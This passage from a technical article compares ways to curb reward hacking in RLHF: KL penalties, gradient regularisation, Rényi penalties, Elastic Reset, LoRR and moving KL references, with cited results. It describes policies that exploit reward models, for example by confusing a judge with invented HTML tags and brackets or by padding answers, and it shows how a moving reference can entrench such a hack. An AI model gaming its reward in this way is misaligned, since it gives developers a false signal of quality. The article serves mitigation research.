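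Some set-ups cancel even this effect. GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of its group's scores, which restores the old scale, so shrinking alone does nothing when the KL penalty is applied outside that division. Retraining the shrunken head to convergence on the same labels also restores the old scale. The random noise in shrink-and-perturb can reorder answers with similar scores, but it doesn't tend to make the order more accurate.

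### What the penalty achieved

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. The penalised policies got higher proxy scores at the same distance, so the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

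Newer evidence on KL penalties is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 and with none. All of the resulting policies showed similar reward hacking when evaluated by a much larger judge. But in the experiments on pessimistic reward models, removing the penalty let the policy badly exploit the ordinary reward model. An early stop is valuable to developers who have no gold model they can use to decide when to stop.

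How much the penalty helps seems to depend on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on held-out problems.

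| Source of the reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checking program, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the worst of this, but it slowed the smaller policy's learning when the reward was hard to exploit. The experiments used a single, untuned penalty strength, so a tuned one might have slowed learning less.

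Gradient regularisation, their alternative, maximises $J - \gamma\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$, where $J$ is now the expected reward alone. This discourages policies whose reward would change sharply if their weights changed slightly. The idea is that hacked answers often sit on narrower peaks of the reward than good answers do. It lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

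The penalty's main weakness is that it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but not in which direction, as Ono and colleagues noted after raising $\beta$ in their own runs. This did harm in one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where the training reward accepted some hacks along with correct answers, but training was already making hacks rarer. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 pulled the policy back to the reference model's mix of hacks and correct answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

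### When a small KL divergence isn't safe

A policy can stay close to the reference and still hack the reward, though developers often assume otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen when the distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while their true quality is no better than the reference policy's.

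The trick is to write an extremely overrated answer very rarely. Suppose the policy gives answers that score above $t$ a total probability of $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 points to its average score. If such answers originally had probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{q}.$$

If the tail is heavy, with $q = 1/t^2$, then at $t = 1{,}000$ the policy writes these answers 1% of the time and the divergence is only about 0.09. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the divergence is below 0.0002. If the tail is light, with $q = e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 10 however large $t$ is, so the penalty works.

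Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens, if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. Gao and colleagues showed that if a proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, but in their experiments the gold score eventually fell.

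The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The best example they found was very unlikely under the reference policy, so writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

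Limiting the reward model's scores rules out this failure entirely, and the penalty that kept InternLM2's scores between −5 and 5 would do that. Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this penalty keeps the inflation of the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Retraining the reward model offers no such guarantee, because the new model may also make extreme errors.

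### What each method costs

A KL penalty needs a frozen copy of the reference model in memory and one pass through it for every answer. In the example from the comparison with ensembles, that means a million extra passes, compared with 1.5 million for retraining the reward model five times. The penalty needs no new labels, never changes the scale of the scores and doesn't interrupt training. But developers have to find a good value of $\beta$, and Ackermann and colleagues tried six values for a single model.

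The penalty also puts a ceiling on improvement. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct with probability $q$. The formula for the best policy then gives a success rate of

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}.$$

| Reference policy's success rate | Ceiling with β = 0.5 | Ceiling with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
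| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the ceiling is below 100% whenever the reference policy is imperfect. In the table, the ceiling matters mainly when the penalty is strong or the reference policy almost never succeeds. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises the same concern about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

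Retraining the reward model places no limit on the policy, and it can change which answer the reward model scores higher, which a KL penalty cannot do. However, it can leave the critic's value estimates wrong, and it may need new labels to be worthwhile.

### Elastic Reset

Policy resets were first proposed for RLHF as a cheap substitute for the KL penalty. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a moving average $\bar\theta$ of the policy's weights $\theta$. After each training step they update it:

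$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

At long intervals, they set the policy to the average, then reset the average to the initial model $\theta_0$. They don't change the reward model or collect new labels. They also keep the critic's weights, which partly makes up for the lack of a replay buffer.

They compared this with ordinary training under a KL penalty on three tasks. In the first, one model translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the English could degrade. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text.

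| Task | Measure | Before training | KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | German (BLEU) | not reported | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Translation | English in between (BLEU) | 36.3 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Positive film reviews | Sentiment score | 0.489 | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Positive film reviews | Perplexity | 32.45 | 33.45 | 33.32 |
| Technical answers, LLaMA-7B | Gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
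| Technical answers, LLaMA-7B | Coding problems solved at the first try | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The English translations and the coding results are the most impressive, because the policy kept abilities that ordinary training damaged. The differences on film reviews are within the margin of error. On the first two tasks, Elastic Reset ran with a much weaker KL penalty than the method it was compared with, so those rows reflect both the resets and the weaker penalty. With no KL penalty on the film reviews, Elastic Reset still matched the best results of the penalised runs.

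These experiments measured drift rather than reward hacking. Noukhovitch and colleagues had no gold model, which they name as a limitation. They judged the technical answers with three reward models trained from different seeds, and these models probably share many errors.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt policy resets. Resetting the policy's weights changes neither the reward nor the penalty, so the best policy stays the same, and a run that trained for long enough would return to it. Resets can therefore protect against reward hacking only by changing the path that training takes. The moving average also loses the influence of the initial weights over time. With $\eta = 0.995$, they make up 61% of the average after 100 updates but under 1% after 1,000. If the policy has been hacking the reward for much longer than that, the average contains the hack too.

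On the film reviews, the full method beat two simpler versions. Of the two, resetting straight to the initial model worked better at high rewards, and resetting to an average that never restarts worked better at low ones.

### Pulling the policy back while reusing data

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply resets to language models so that they can reuse data more often, which is also why Nikishin's team first used resets. They first tested whether a language model could develop primacy bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one small batch of mathematics data 200 times, then on the rest of the data as usual. Its score on the mathematics part of a broad exam benchmark never caught up with that of a normally trained model. This is some of the most direct evidence of primacy bias in a language model, though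 the overtraining was as artificial as in the original experiment with robots.

Their method, LoRR, goes through each batch of prompts several times, three to five times as often as usual. Each pass has these steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to every prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
2. For some prompts, a saved pair from the original dataset replaces the new one. The share of saved pairs falls to half by the last pass.
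3. The policy's weights move part of the way back to their initial values, keeping a share $\alpha$ of what training has changed.
4. The policy trains on a mixture of DPO and ordinary imitation of the best answers.
5. The KL reference becomes the current policy.

Liu and colleagues call step 3 shrink-and-perturb, but it adds no noise and pulls the weights towards those of the initial language model. A change to the weights fades quickly unless training renews it. With $\alpha = 0.8$, for example, about a third of the change would be left after five passes. But if the reward model still rewards a hack, step 4 can renew it on every pass.

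LoRR reportedly improved several preference-training methods on mathematics and general reasoning. But it changes the data, the loss, the weights and the KL reference together, so the overall gains can't be attributed specifically to the weight reset. The benchmarks also measure correct answers, not how far a reward model's scores have diverged from human judgment.

### Moving the KL reference

Other researchers have used step 5 of LoRR, which is itself a reset, without the other steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The KL term gradually came to dominate the objective, and the policy's updates shrank. When validation scores stalled or dropped, the developers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's averages. Scores had fallen towards the end of the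 first run, and after a reset they improved again with the same settings.

The final model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding over its starting point, but its training also included new data, changed rewards and more answers per prompt. Programs checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. In one stage the model began repeating its answers without stopping, and the developers responded by changing the reward to penalise answers that didn't end properly, rather than by doing a reset.

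What a reference reset does to the best policy follows from the earlier formula. Suppose each stage of training reaches its best policy, which then becomes the next reference. Every stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $i$ stages

$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{i\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the best policy for the original reference with a penalty of only $\beta/i$. Moving the reference therefore has the opposite effect to shrinking the reward head, so we would expect it to increase reward hacking.

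Ackermann and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained summarisers against reward models fitted to about 278,000 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs and judged the final summaries. The reward model stayed fixed throughout training. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
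| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

No fixed value of $\beta$ matched the resets. Lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$ while keeping the original reference helped, but less than the resets did. The resets therefore did not work only by loosening the penalty. This fits the 2025 experiments with reweighted labels, where moving the reference accounted for most of the gain.

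Their explanation is that each stage uses a strong penalty (0.2 to 0.4 for the smaller Pythia model, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for a fixed reference) and continues after the reward has stopped rising. The gradient then shrinks, and the policy settles on a broader peak. The reward model's error on the policy's current answers fell at the same time. This may be related to an earlier observation by Gao and colleagues about PPO's own limit on each update, which holds the policy near a recent version of itself. The limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than a penalty tied to the initial policy, though they couldn't explain why.

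The advantage of reference resets didn't carry over to general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses. Reference resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with three sizes of Qwen model, while an ordinary KL penalty scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Gradient regularisation beat both, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, and needs far fewer training steps than reference resets.

The reference can also move gradually. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tests both sudden and gradual updates in DPO, aiming to keep the policy from drifting in ways that make preferred answers less likely. When Ackermann and colleagues tested the sudden version, its results were within two points of ordinary DPO. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the reference for GRPO, together with a new way of estimating the KL term. The combination raised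 a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%. The paper's analysis implies that, under a steady push from the reward, the average trails the policy by a constant distance, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go.

### Why a strong penalty and a moving reference can work together

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason for moving the reference. They measure a policy's coverage by

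$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best answers}\mid x)}\right],$$

the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best answer. They show that policy-gradient training can make this much worse while the reward rises.

A small example shows how that starts. Suppose a policy writes the best answer, worth 1, with probability 17%, a good answer worth 0.9 with probability 70%, and a bad one worth 0 with probability 13%. The average reward is 0.8. If each answer has its own weight, the gradient on that weight is the answer's probability times its reward minus the average, which gives 0.17 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.034 for the best answer and 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.07 for the good one. The good answer's weight increases more only because the policy already writes that answer more often. A small update raises the average reward but makes the best answer slightly less likely.

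Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this continues until the best answer almost disappears, even though the initial policy needed at most six attempts to produce it. Training then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the initial policy doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is too weak to preserve the best answer. With a moving reference, each stage can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. They prove that this method reaches a near-optimal policy when only a final layer on frozen features is trained, and that the data and training required depend on the initial policy's coverage.

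The theory takes the reward as given, so if the reward model scores a hack highest, the same guarantee applies to the hack, and reference resets help the policy find it efficiently.

### How a moving reference can lock in a hack

The padding example shows the danger. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that pads 10% of the time, successive stages would have these results if each reached its best policy:

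| Stages completed | Share of padded answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 99.5% |

With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 33% however long training went on.

Suppose that after three stages developers collect new labels and correct the reward model, so that the padded answer scores two points below the concise one. If the KL reference is still the original policy, the best policy pads 1.5% of the time. If the reference is the policy from stage three, the best policy still pads 58% of the time despite the corrected reward model, because the KL penalty now penalizes the policy for moving away from the hack. Another stage would reduce the share to about 15%.

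Ackermann and colleagues attribute part of their method's success to the penalty, which keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage. The penalty would also keep the policy near a bad region. They also warn that a reward model could have a broad peak in the wrong place, where a falling gradient would look like a good sign. They didn't see this in their experiments, but a consistent bias towards long answers might well produce such a peak.

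Developers can reduce the risk by having people compare the new policy with the old reference before the new policy replaces it, and by keeping earlier references. When new labels reveal a hack, they can return the KL reference to a version from before the hack appeared, so that the penalty and the corrected reward model both discourage it.
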